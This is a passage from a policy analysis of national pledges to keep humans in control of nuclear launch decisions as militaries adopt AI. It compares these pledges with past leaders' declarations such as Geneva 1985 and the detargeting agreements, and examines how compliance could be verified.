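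A rule agreed in New York would still have left out the four nuclear-armed states outside the five recognised powers. Pakistan's delegate told the First Committee in October 2025 that his country considers the treaty discriminatory and is not bound by anything its review conferences conclude. India refuses to join as a state without nuclear weapons, the only status the treaty leaves open to it. The rule could have influenced both countries, but neither would have helped write it.

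### The two states that have said nothing

Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states with no known statement on human control. Both voted against Resolution 80/23 and neither explained its vote, although both spoke in the committee about other nuclear resolutions.

Israel has stayed silent because its long-standing policy is to neither confirm nor deny that it has nuclear weapons. Promising who would decide to use them would amount to admitting that it has them. Israel could endorse a general principle for all nuclear-armed states without counting itself among them, but it has not.

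North Korea has no such difficulty. Its delegate told the committee that its status as a nuclear-weapon state was written into its constitution and irreversible. A promise of human control would let it present itself as a responsible nuclear power, as others have done. But the promise would be hard to reconcile with a law that North Korea adopted in September 2022, six weeks after the joint paper. The law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system of the country's nuclear forces. It does not specify whether officers or machines would launch the strike.

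## What did earlier leaders' declarations about nuclear war achieve?

Human control over nuclear weapons still rests on what governments have declared, alone or in small groups. Leaders made declarations about nuclear war long before AI became a concern, and enough time has passed to judge whether the older ones succeeded. In the most famous, made at a summit in Geneva in November 1985, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the joint statement on the Reagan Library's website (1985). Two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, though mostly for reasons other than the declaration.

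### Where the words came from

Reagan had used the sentence for years before he met Gorbachev. He included it in an address of 17 April 1982 (Reagan Library, 1982) and told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." He then defended nuclear deterrence to those who doubted it, arguing that a balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union, including a nuclear balance, had prevented another world war.

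Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* connects the change in Reagan's language with the growth of the anti-nuclear movement. Senior American officials were touring Western Europe to promote the administration's nuclear policies, and the head of the US Information Agency reported that Reagan's understanding of the movement's fears was the most compelling part of his new image. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) dates the sentence to a speech in Japan's parliament in November 1983, but Reagan had already used it in the address 19 months earlier.

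Reagan also seems to have meant what he said. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, trace his dislike of nuclear weapons partly to a 1979 visit to the American headquarters that tracks incoming missiles. The general in command admitted that a single large Soviet missile "would blow us away" and that his staff could give an American city only ten to fifteen minutes' warning. Many of Reagan's advisers believed he could never have brought himself to order the use of nuclear weapons.

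The push for a joint declaration came from the Soviet side. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan on 12 September 1985 and proposed an understanding on the "inadmissibility of nuclear war" and other general principles. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then proposed specific wording. Reagan replied on 31 October, in *Letter From President Reagan to Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev*, that he had often made his view clear.

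On 11 November 1985, a Soviet diplomat gave the Americans a draft communiqué for the summit that already contained the sentence about nuclear war. The draft survives in a file of White House papers, the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron November 1985 (4)*. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later said the words came "right out of an earlier Reagan speech", and historians usually credit them to Reagan. The words were his, but Soviet officials put them in the draft, perhaps because Reagan could hardly refuse to sign his own sentence.

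### What each side feared

American officials suspected a trap. The Soviet government's main aim was to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them in space. On 4 November the Defense Intelligence Agency warned the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that Moscow would try to get the United States to accept new "principles" for preventing nuclear war, as a step towards making it abandon SDI. The agency also expected Moscow to propose a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

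Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council, recommended taking no action on the draft communiqué and continuing to discuss only the items that interested the Americans. The other options he listed were exchanging more proposed wording with the Soviets or telling them that an overall document was unlikely.

Soviet officials, for their part, feared that a missile shield would let the United States strike first and then block the weakened Soviet reply. According to Hunt and Reynolds, the Soviets also took the lack of an American draft as a sign that Washington was not serious about the summit, but there was no draft because Reagan's advisers could not agree about SDI. Gorbachev had warned Reagan in March that trust would suffer if a leader spoke "as if in two languages", one in private and another in public.

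The Americans dealt with these fears by accepting the sentence that nuclear war cannot be won without the surrounding Soviet language that might have constrained them. The Soviet draft said the two countries "will base their relations on the fact" that nuclear war cannot be won, but in the final statement they only agree that it cannot. The draft also said that neither side would seek military superiority "or infringe in any other way" on the other's legitimate security interests, which Moscow could have quoted against SDI. The final text kept only the promise about superiority. The draft's promise to observe strictly the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences does not appear in the final passages on security or on the arms talks.

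### The drafting in Geneva

The summit opened on 19 November without an agreed text. Rozanne Ridgway, the senior American drafter, spent the first night listening to Soviet ideas and reported, "There is not a single formulation of ours they can accept." Shultz recalls in *Cold War*, an extract from his memoirs, that she thought the Soviet negotiators were punishing the Americans for having refused to discuss a communiqué earlier. Reagan authorised a real negotiation only on the second day.

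That evening Shultz got Gorbachev to confirm several points in front of the Soviet delegation, including the principle of halving strategic weapons and the possibility of a separate, interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Soviet negotiators then refused to accept a cultural exchange agreement unless the Americans made concessions on air travel, and Ridgway walked out. Shultz returned to the leaders' dinner and accused the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Georgi Kornienko, of obstructing what Gorbachev had agreed. An interpreter heard Gorbachev tell Kornienko, "We don't go back on our agreements." The drafters resumed at midnight and finished at about six in the morning.

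The quarrel that nearly stopped the statement was thus about airlines and cultural exchanges. Shultz does not report any dispute in Geneva over the sentence on nuclear war. There may have been one, because nobody has found a formal record of the overnight talks between Ridgway and her Soviet counterpart, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But both governments had found the words acceptable before their delegations arrived. When Shultz told Kornienko that the result came from give-and-take, Kornienko replied that the Soviets had done all the giving.

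### From Geneva to the treaty of 1987

Gorbachev emphasised the sentence more at home than Reagan did. According to the National Security Archive (2005), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, Gorbachev stressed it repeatedly and played down the quarrel over SDI, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had kept SDI and pressed Gorbachev on human rights. The Soviet parliament passed a resolution that called the understanding "extremely important". In the translation held by DTIC, the US government's library of defence documents, the resolution rephrases the sentence to say that nobody must ever unleash a nuclear war and that such a war could have no winners.

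Six months after the summit, the declaration looked like a failure. The two leaders had promised in the same statement to accelerate arms talks, but the talks did not speed up. In May 1986, Reagan concluded in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that the Soviet government had not followed up constructively on the commitments made in Geneva. He also saw no slowing of the Soviet build-up of strategic weapons.

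Gorbachev was frustrated too. In January 1986 he had published a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, which Reagan admired as a "propaganda move" but resented because he had received only a day's notice. In April a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Gorbachev told his colleagues that this mere "puff" had given them all a sense of nuclear war. He also believed that the Soviet economy could not support another arms race. Hunt and Reynolds put military spending at 20 or 30 per cent of the country's output.

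In September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a short meeting to break the deadlock, and he and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October. They came close to an agreement on intermediate-range missiles that would have left none in Europe and 100 on each side elsewhere. But Gorbachev insisted on a single package that also confined SDI research to laboratories. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition and offered to settle the intermediate-range missiles separately. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December.

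The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side's inspectors check the other's compliance. Writing those rules was far harder than agreeing on a one-sentence declaration. In *The INF Treaty Part III* (2016), part of ADST's oral history of American diplomacy, an American participant remembered a cycle of "nightmare, dream, nightmare, dream". Each time the team thought of a way to close one loophole, its own members found another, until they had to accept a version that was "as good as we can get".

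### How much the sentence contributed

Participants and historians give several explanations for the treaty, none of which features the sentence prominently. In an interview with The Foreign Service Journal (2016), Shultz credited American military and economic strength and the deployment of new American missiles in Europe despite Soviet pressure and large protests. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* names Reagan's ambition, Gorbachev's wish to reduce or abolish nuclear weapons, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze's skill in managing the Washington bureaucracy. Hunt and Reynolds emphasise the trust that the two leaders built face to face, along with Soviet economic strain and Chernobyl.

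Some of these causes predate the summit. Reagan had offered in 1981 to give up the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and the two governments had agreed in January 1985, before Gorbachev took power, to resume arms talks. The treaty therefore seems plausible without the sentence, but very unlikely without Gorbachev or the later summits.

Another line of the Geneva statement has a better claim to having achieved something. The leaders called for early progress on "an interim INF agreement", and Shultz took this as the first sign that intermediate-range missiles might be treated separately. That separation made the 1987 treaty possible. Gorbachev rejected it at Reykjavik and accepted it again four months later, so the line did not bind him. But it gave negotiators on both sides a specific task that their leaders had approved.

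The sentence had some effect. Shultz writes that Reagan and Gorbachev cited it "again and again" in later meetings. They reaffirmed it at their Moscow summit in 1988 as a "solemn conviction", according to the text on Alpha History, a history website. It also gave Gorbachev something to show colleagues who might otherwise have seen only Reagan's refusal to give up SDI. That may have helped him continue a policy that had produced little else, though he had strong reasons to continue anyway. The National Security Archive judges that the Geneva summit mattered mainly as a "fundamental learning experience" for the leaders, and Shultz thought the most important result was that they "had hit it off as human beings".

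The fears of 1985 also turned out to be exaggerated. The sentence did not force Reagan to give up SDI, and the United States did not promise to refrain from using nuclear weapons first.

### The five powers' statement of January 2022

Biden and Putin revived the sentence at a summit in Geneva in June 2021, as the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung notes. They also started a dialogue on strategic stability, meaning conditions in which neither side has a reason to strike first. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers adopted the sentence together, the first time China, France and the United Kingdom had joined such a text.

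Little is public about how the five governments agreed on the statement. France was coordinating their talks, and Russia has since claimed to have initiated the statement. The timing suggests it was meant for the NPT review conference, which was due to open on 4 January until the pandemic forced another delay a few days before. A joint statement would have let the five governments answer complaints that they were neglecting their duty to disarm.

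The wording helps explain why none of the leaders found it hard to sign. After the famous sentence, they added that any nuclear weapons still in existence should "serve defensive purposes", discourage aggression and help to prevent war. Each government could still believe that its own arsenal did this. The leaders also said they wished to work towards "a world without nuclear weapons", but set no date and began no new negotiation.

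Seven weeks later, on 24 February, Russia invaded Ukraine. In his speech that morning Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty". In September, as he moved to annex parts of Ukraine, he said that Russia would use all the means at its disposal to defend its territory and that this was "not a bluff".

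Putin did not openly contradict the January statement. It rules out fighting a nuclear war, whereas he was threatening one to keep other countries out of a conventional war he had started. Russian officials could describe the threats as deterrence, which the statement expressly allowed. Most other governments saw an aggressor using nuclear weapons as a shield, which is hard to call a "defensive purpose". But the five leaders had not defined "defensive", and there was no procedure for deciding who was right.

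The statement also did not keep related talks going. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion, when the two sides had met only three times under Biden, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in early 2026 without a replacement.

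Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, but three factors that did not depend on the January statement explain this better than the statement does. Nuclear strikes would have brought Russia limited military benefit, the United States threatened severe consequences, and China and India made their opposition known.

The statement did give other governments something to quote. In the 2022 joint paper, Britain, France and the United States claimed to be carrying it out and told Russia to return to it. Russia's diplomats were still invoking it against the West in 2026. The statement was of some use to both sides in argument, but it did not change what Russia did in the first seven weeks after it was issued.

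### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in a declaration on 19 November 2026, after meeting for about 80 minutes. In its only other sentence on nuclear weapons, they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to the text published by Xinhua.

The Shenzhen statement is thin compared with the Geneva statement. Reagan and Gorbachev referred to negotiations already under way and named a target of halving nuclear arms. The three leaders in Shenzhen had no such negotiations to refer to, and they dropped the language about a world without nuclear weapons that their governments had accepted in 2022.

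Human control is missing too, although it had already been proposed. The day before the summit, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, listed the outcomes it would consider productive. The first was a commitment by all three countries to meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use, with senior officials assigned to discuss AI and nuclear risk. NTI also suggested that each country review its own nuclear systems for AI-related dangers.

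No government has explained the omission. All three had already made some statement of their own about human control, so a shared sentence would have been a small step. Russia's insistence on choosing its own terms may have been an obstacle, and Trump and Xi discussed military AI separately. But the declaration is very short and mostly about other subjects, so perhaps nobody proposed one.

Putin acknowledged at a news conference that the declaration did not set ambitious goals, The Korea Times reported. But he also said that the leaders had held an open discussion and that perhaps none of them had expected it.

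Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the repetition of the 1985 sentence "positive" but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy". In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he judged the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He pointed out that China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He therefore does not see another dialogue as much of a concession. He wants all five to freeze the size of their arsenals, and Washington and Moscow to start negotiating a successor to New START.

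Others thought the meeting served different purposes. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, found the passage against international courts most interesting. He thought Putin had gained an "escape from pariah status" and Trump only a photograph. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment".

There were a few hints of progress. China has traditionally said it will not join arms control talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat this condition in the remarks Beijing published before the meeting. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the three countries would stay in contact at working level. The Geneva declaration also looked empty after six months, so it would be unfair to call the Shenzhen declaration a failure after little more than two weeks.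 However, negotiators were already at work when Reagan and Gorbachev left Geneva.

### Missiles aimed at nobody

The closest parallel to the human control pledges is a pair of agreements from the 1990s. On 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that by 30 May the United States and Russia would stop aiming their strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Clinton made a similar agreement with President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing on 27 June 1998. Unlike the 1985 sentence, which was about war in general, these promises were about how nuclear forces operated from day to day.

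Detargeting, as officials called it, meant changing the instructions stored in a missile's guidance system. The Americans left some missiles with no target loaded and set others to fall in the open ocean. If one of them launched because of a fault, it would probably land in the sea instead of on a city.

But the old targets remained on file, and crews could restore them within minutes or even seconds. Neither agreement provided for inspections, and a missile in its silo looks the same from outside whatever targets its computer holds. The greater danger was probably that a president would order a launch because of a false alarm, and detargeting offered no protection against that because the crew would load the real targets first.

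Clinton told American audiences many times that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. The claim was accurate as far as anyone knew, but it suggested more safety than a change to the missiles' targeting settings could provide. A promise of human control could similarly mislead people who take it to mean that no software will influence a decision to launch.

The American agreement with China came about in much the same way as the Lima statement. China wanted the two countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, but the United States refused. Jiang accepted a more limited promise, as Xi later did. Jiang's promise required little change from China, which was generally thought to store its warheads apart from its missiles.

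The agreements lasted surprisingly well on paper. All five recognised nuclear powers declared in 2000 that they were not targeting any state, and they repeated this in the January 2022 statement. But this is poor evidence of restraint, because governments gave up almost nothing to keep the promise, could have broken it without being detected, and had no reason to renounce it. The agreements also did not lead to further limits on weapons, although supporters had hoped they would build confidence.

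Detargeting was in one respect more substantial than the pledges on human control, because it required both militaries to do something by a fixed date, even if only to change a setting. Under the Lima statement, the two governments are expected to "maintain" what they already have.

### When a declaration has mattered

Only the Geneva declaration was followed by a major change in nuclear forces, and a single success is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, its circumstances differed from those of the later declarations in ways that plausibly mattered.

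| Declaration | Nuclear arms talks at the time | Further leaders' meeting in the text | Leaders in office two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1985 | Under way since March 1985 | Yes, "in the nearest future" | Both |
| Five powers, January 2022 | US–Russian dialogue, until the invasion | No | All except Britain's Boris Johnson |
| Lima, 2024 | None; China had broken them off | No | Xi only |
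| Shenzhen, 2026 | None; a dialogue promised | No | Not yet known |

In Geneva, the leaders attached their sentence to work that officials were already doing, so the negotiators did not have to wait for a new forum. The statement also set out which problems to solve first. The two men expected to meet again. Gorbachev overruled his deputy foreign minister to get the statement finished, and he asked for the Reykjavik meeting when the talks stalled. Someone senior has to return to a declaration when officials lose interest or obstruct one another.

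Above all, both leaders wanted more than the declaration. Reagan wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons and Gorbachev needed to spend less on them, so each had reason to keep trying after a failed meeting. Events in 2021 and 2022 show that the other conditions are not enough without this one. Biden and Putin had a dialogue, their officials met three times, and both men remained in office, but Putin wanted control of Ukraine more than arms control, and the dialogue collapsed.

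The Lima statement met none of these conditions when Biden and Xi agreed on it. The nuclear talks had broken off, so the leaders had no negotiators to instruct. Biden was about to leave office, and no public account shows Trump renewing the statement with Xi since. Sullivan hoped for further steps, but nothing China has published suggests that Xi saw the statement as a first step.

Geneva may be too high a standard for the Lima statement, however. Reagan and Gorbachev wanted to remove thousands of weapons, which a statement alone could not do. Biden and Xi wanted to preserve an existing practice, and a promise to do that can succeed without a treaty or a second summit. The detargeting agreements are therefore a better comparison. They suggest that the Lima statement could survive changes of president and years of bad relations, but that outsiders would learn very little from it about either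 country's forces.

No new technology made it more attractive to aim missiles at Russia in peacetime, but better AI gives armed forces a growing reason to let it do more of the work that leads to a nuclear decision. A promise to maintain human control will therefore need more attention as AI improves. The AI channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September and the dialogue promised in Shenzhen could both provide that attention, but neither president has publicly told his officials to raise the Lima sentence in either.

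## Could anyone tell whether a pledge was broken?

If a nuclear-armed state broke its pledge to keep humans in control, other governments would probably learn of it only from a spy, a defector or an accident. Limits on missiles are much easier to check, because a silo takes months to dig and stays in one place, so satellites can photograph it. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on such photographs when they first limited their missiles in the 1970s.

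Satellites cannot detect changes to software, so if engineers removed the step at which an officer confirms a warning, the radar and the command centre would look the same from above. Engineers could make the change overnight and reverse it before inspectors visited. The detargeting agreements of the 1990s had the same weakness.

An inspector would also struggle to know where to look. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. To check the 2022 promise of human control over actions "informing" a decision, an inspector would have to follow the data through all of these. Even where an officer was present, the inspector would still need to know whether that officer could recognise a mistake.

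### The danger of letting inspectors in

Inspectors could see more than satellites can, but the same access would help an enemy plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides will not reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

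In Iraq before the 2003 war, for example, Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in some of the palaces that inspectors needed to search. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

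This problem is worse for nuclear command and control. To confirm that a person judges each missile warning, inspectors would have to learn what sets off an alarm, how the data travel, how long officers take and how the leader hears the result. An enemy with that knowledge could feed false data to the sensors, cut the links, or time a strike to kill the leader before an order went out. Software in a warning centre is also small, quick to produce and hard to tell apart from what is permitted, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive when the thing being limited has these traits.

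Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without exposing military secrets. In the talks on the INF Treaty of 1987, the Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors at their own sites on those terms. They later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. A comparable device for human control would have to detect whether an officer had really exercised judgment, which no sensor does.

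Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, inspectors monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Nuclear command has no civilian part that a state could open to inspectors instead. A neutral inspectorate could in principle report whether a state was complying and nothing else, but both sides would have to trust it, and the Iraq inspections give them reason not to.

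### What governments could do instead

Most recent proposals would give other governments some evidence of whether a pledge was being kept, or make a breach easier to recognise, without requiring inspections or opening the warning centres to outsiders.

| Measure | What it would show | What it would reveal to an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Who must approve what, on paper | Little, if it leaves out timings and procedures |
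| Agreed definitions | Nothing directly, but a breach would be easier to name | Almost nothing |
| Fail-safe reviews | That people outside the nuclear forces have looked for faults | Little, unless the findings leak |
| Shared testing standards | How a state says it tests its software | Little from the method, much from the results |
| Exercises | Whether officers can overrule a machine | Reaction times and weak points |
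| Notification of incidents | The faults a state chooses to report | That a system can fail, and perhaps how |
| Code of conduct | Possible breaches that affect the other side's systems | Almost nothing |

### Doctrine and definitions

Resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put human control into practice. France already publishes more than most. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, describes the *Contrôle gouvernemental*, a section of the French defence code that sets out separate chains of responsibility for keeping the weapons secure and for carrying out an order. The government updated the section in 2024 to address new threats to information systems, and it has an established way of reporting to parliament on these controls. Britain has no single document of this kind. A foreign reader can learn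 from the French code how the system is supposed to work, but not what the software does.

Legislators, journalists and former officers can also compare practice with published rules, though this works better in some countries than in others. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Senators can question such a claim in public, but Chinese generals face no comparable questioning. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without inspections, so China could learn more about American compliance than the United States could learn about China's.

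An accusation of cheating will not be very convincing while human control has no agreed definition. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the United States and China to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of automation. Jiang and Melanie Sisson, an American scholar at the Brookings Institution, published their proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su and Chernavski, 2025) similarly suggests that governments work out how much human control they require and set red lines for AI in nuclear and related systems.

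An opponent would learn almost nothing about a state's forces from a definition, but might learn something from the negotiations, because each government would have to show which kinds of automation it wanted to keep. Unofficial experts have made a modest start on defining terms. American and Chinese teams convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University decided to write parallel lists of terms, and the American list appears in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The lists record what each side means but do not commit either side to a common meaning.

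An essay in War on the Rocks proposes setting a maximum acceptable probability of accidental nuclear launch instead. This would avoid arguments about exactly what a human must do, since only the level of risk would count. But nobody could measure that risk directly. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch, but there would be a one-in-twenty chance of such a record even if the yearly risk were nearly 4 per cent. A government would have to calculate the risk from a model of its own system, and Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole system in a real crisis.

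### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines a state's safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The US Air Force was using the term "fail safe" by 1958 for a rule that bombers launched on alert would not continue to their targets without a further order, so a bomber whose radio broke would turn back.

According to Berghofer, the United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, and Congress mandated both. An independent commission conducted the first between 1990 and 1992. Its recommendations led the navy to add coded control devices to its submarine-launched Trident missiles in the late 1990s. Congress ordered the second in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, citing new threats in cyber, space and information warfare. The reviewers finished shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025.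 By that October, his administration had made no public statement about it.

The reviewers had access to classified information but did not belong to the organisations that run the nuclear forces. They were like neutral inspectors, except that they reported to their own government. This largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem, because no foreigner sees the findings, which amount to a list of weaknesses, but foreign governments must therefore take the results on trust. They can see only that a review took place, who conducted it and, occasionally, a change such as the devices on the Trident missiles.

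Reviews could still reveal that a government has unknowingly broken its pledge, which foreign inspectors might miss. Shanahan warns that leaders may not realize AI has shaped their picture of a crisis if it was used in an ordinary intelligence or planning system.

He wants military and intelligence leaders to study every system that could influence a nuclear decision, with help from technology companies and universities, and to update the studies as AI advances. They would also have teams attack the systems to find faults. He would require American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The disclosure rule may be the most practical of these ideas, because it would leave a record for later reviewers to check.

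The European Leadership Network, NTI and two other organisations have promoted fail-safe reviews since 2020. In 2025, the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, called for regular reviews. Berghofer wants Britain, France and the United States to describe their safeguards in a joint NPT paper and to brief their NATO allies. She also wants Britain to say more about a secretive group that appears to monitor weaknesses in its deterrent.

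Berghofer acknowledges that Russia and China might not reciprocate, that a joint paper with the United States was unlikely, and that some states without nuclear weapons distrust risk reduction. French officials tend to reject the term "fail-safe", which is also hard to translate into Chinese or Russian. She therefore suggests that the five recognised nuclear powers begin with a glossary and then exchange the basic principles of their safeguards.

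### Tests and exercises

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds an advantage in AI's commercial origins. Companies' standards and tests are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

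Two governments might agree to test warning software on data it had never processed. Describing the method would reveal little, but sharing the results would show an enemy when the software fails. Even good results would not prove that people were in control, because officers may stop questioning a system that is nearly always right.

A commander could test human control more directly by inserting false alarms into a drill and counting how many the officers rejected. No government would want to share the results with a rival, because they would reveal how fast its officers react and what deceives them. Officials from rival states could play through an invented crisis together, but that would show nothing about their real systems. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient".

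### Incidents and a code of conduct

Governments have made the most progress on incident notification, through the AI channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Scott Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangement includes no verification or enforcement. She calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals communicate and makes them less opaque to each other.

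Over time, incident reports could show what kinds of systems each country runs and how candid it is about failures. But a government would have good reason to hide a fault in its nuclear warning software, unless it thought the other side was about to mistake the fault for an attack.

Jiang also wants a dedicated military hotline, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, and the other country might take the response for an attack. The first country could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered the response.

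The existing military line between the United States and China has a poor record. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A leader may have only minutes to decide how to respond to a missile warning.

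A code of conduct would list what each state promises not to do. Sisson and Jiang have proposed rules that could go into one. Sisson would allow only humans to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. The existing pledges do not cover such attacks.

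A rule about attacks would be easier to monitor than a rule about a state's own procedures, because the victim might detect an intrusion into its own network. But proving that no human had ordered the attack would be much harder. Sisson warns that the victim might struggle to tell an accident from a deliberate order. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems would avoid that difficulty, but armed forces would have to give up more. Neither government has publicly endorsed the two scholars' proposals.

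The Arms Control Today feature *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into "operational safeguards". In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan suggested that Trump and Xi might begin this work at their September meeting, but the two leaders agreed only on ways to talk and to report incidents.

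### Keeping a promise that nobody can check

Verification matters less if neither side wants to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find that states can make agreements without inspections when the temptation to cheat is low enough that they can rely on what they observe for themselves. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships.

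Coe and Vaynman write the condition as an inequality. Without the discount they apply to future gains, a state keeps an agreement of this kind if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which equals the chance of success (λ) times the gain from success (G), minus the cost of trying (k). The left side is the expected penalty. The cheat loses the benefit of the agreement (S) if the effort succeeds and so becomes known, or if the other side detects it first, which has probability τ.

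Suppose the agreement is worth 10, and cheating costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of success. If success would bring a gain of 35, the temptation is 6, and the agreement holds only if the other side has at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If the gain is only 15, the temptation falls to 2, and the agreement holds even if the other side could never detect such an attempt.

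The second result assumes that successful cheating becomes known, because a state gains bargaining power by revealing a new weapon. A state that automated retaliation to deter an attack would have a similar reason to reveal it. But a state that automated its warning system to save time could keep the change secret. If nobody could ever find out, the state would face no penalty for cheating, and it would keep its promise only if it thought automation was not worth the cost and danger.

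Defenders of the pledges can reply that leaders do take this view of launch decisions. A leader who handed the decision to software would give up enormous personal power and risk a war caused by a fault. Lonergan notes that China also considers the risks AI poses to the security of the regime and the party, which may make its leaders especially reluctant to delegate. In a 2021 position paper, China acknowledged that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

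Coe and Vaynman set aside cases where a state does not want to arm, since it needs no agreement to stop it. But in their model each side knows what the other stands to gain. Washington and Beijing do not know this about each other, and either might automate out of fear that the other already had. The NSCAI had this situation in mind in 2021 when it argued that promises could be stabilising even if nobody could verify them.

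That argument is more convincing for the launch decision than for the work that precedes it. Armed forces have strong reasons to use AI in warning and analysis, where human checks take time. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne. Verification is therefore more necessary for the 2022 joint paper than for the Lima statement, and it would be harder because the paper covers more systems.

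A state's reasons for keeping humans in charge of launch could also weaken. Shanahan warns that AI may help states find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. A government that lost confidence in those forces would have more to gain from automatic retaliation. If it adopted such a system to avoid losing its weapons rather than to deter an attack, its rivals might not learn of it until it fired.

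## Do the pledges change what states do?

Other governments can rarely check whether a state keeps humans in control, but they may still learn something about its intentions from a pledge, and the pledge may change how the state behaves. Either can happen without the other. A government might truthfully tell its rivals about plans it would have followed anyway. Or it might make a promise that nobody abroad believes, but that its own lawyers and legislators later hold it to.

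### What a costless promise can reveal

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself make the sender worse off, whether it is true or false. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message about it. The receiver, who understands the sender's motives, then takes an action that affects them both. In this model, the sender reveals only a broad range that contains the truth, and the receiver learns more when the two sides want similar things.

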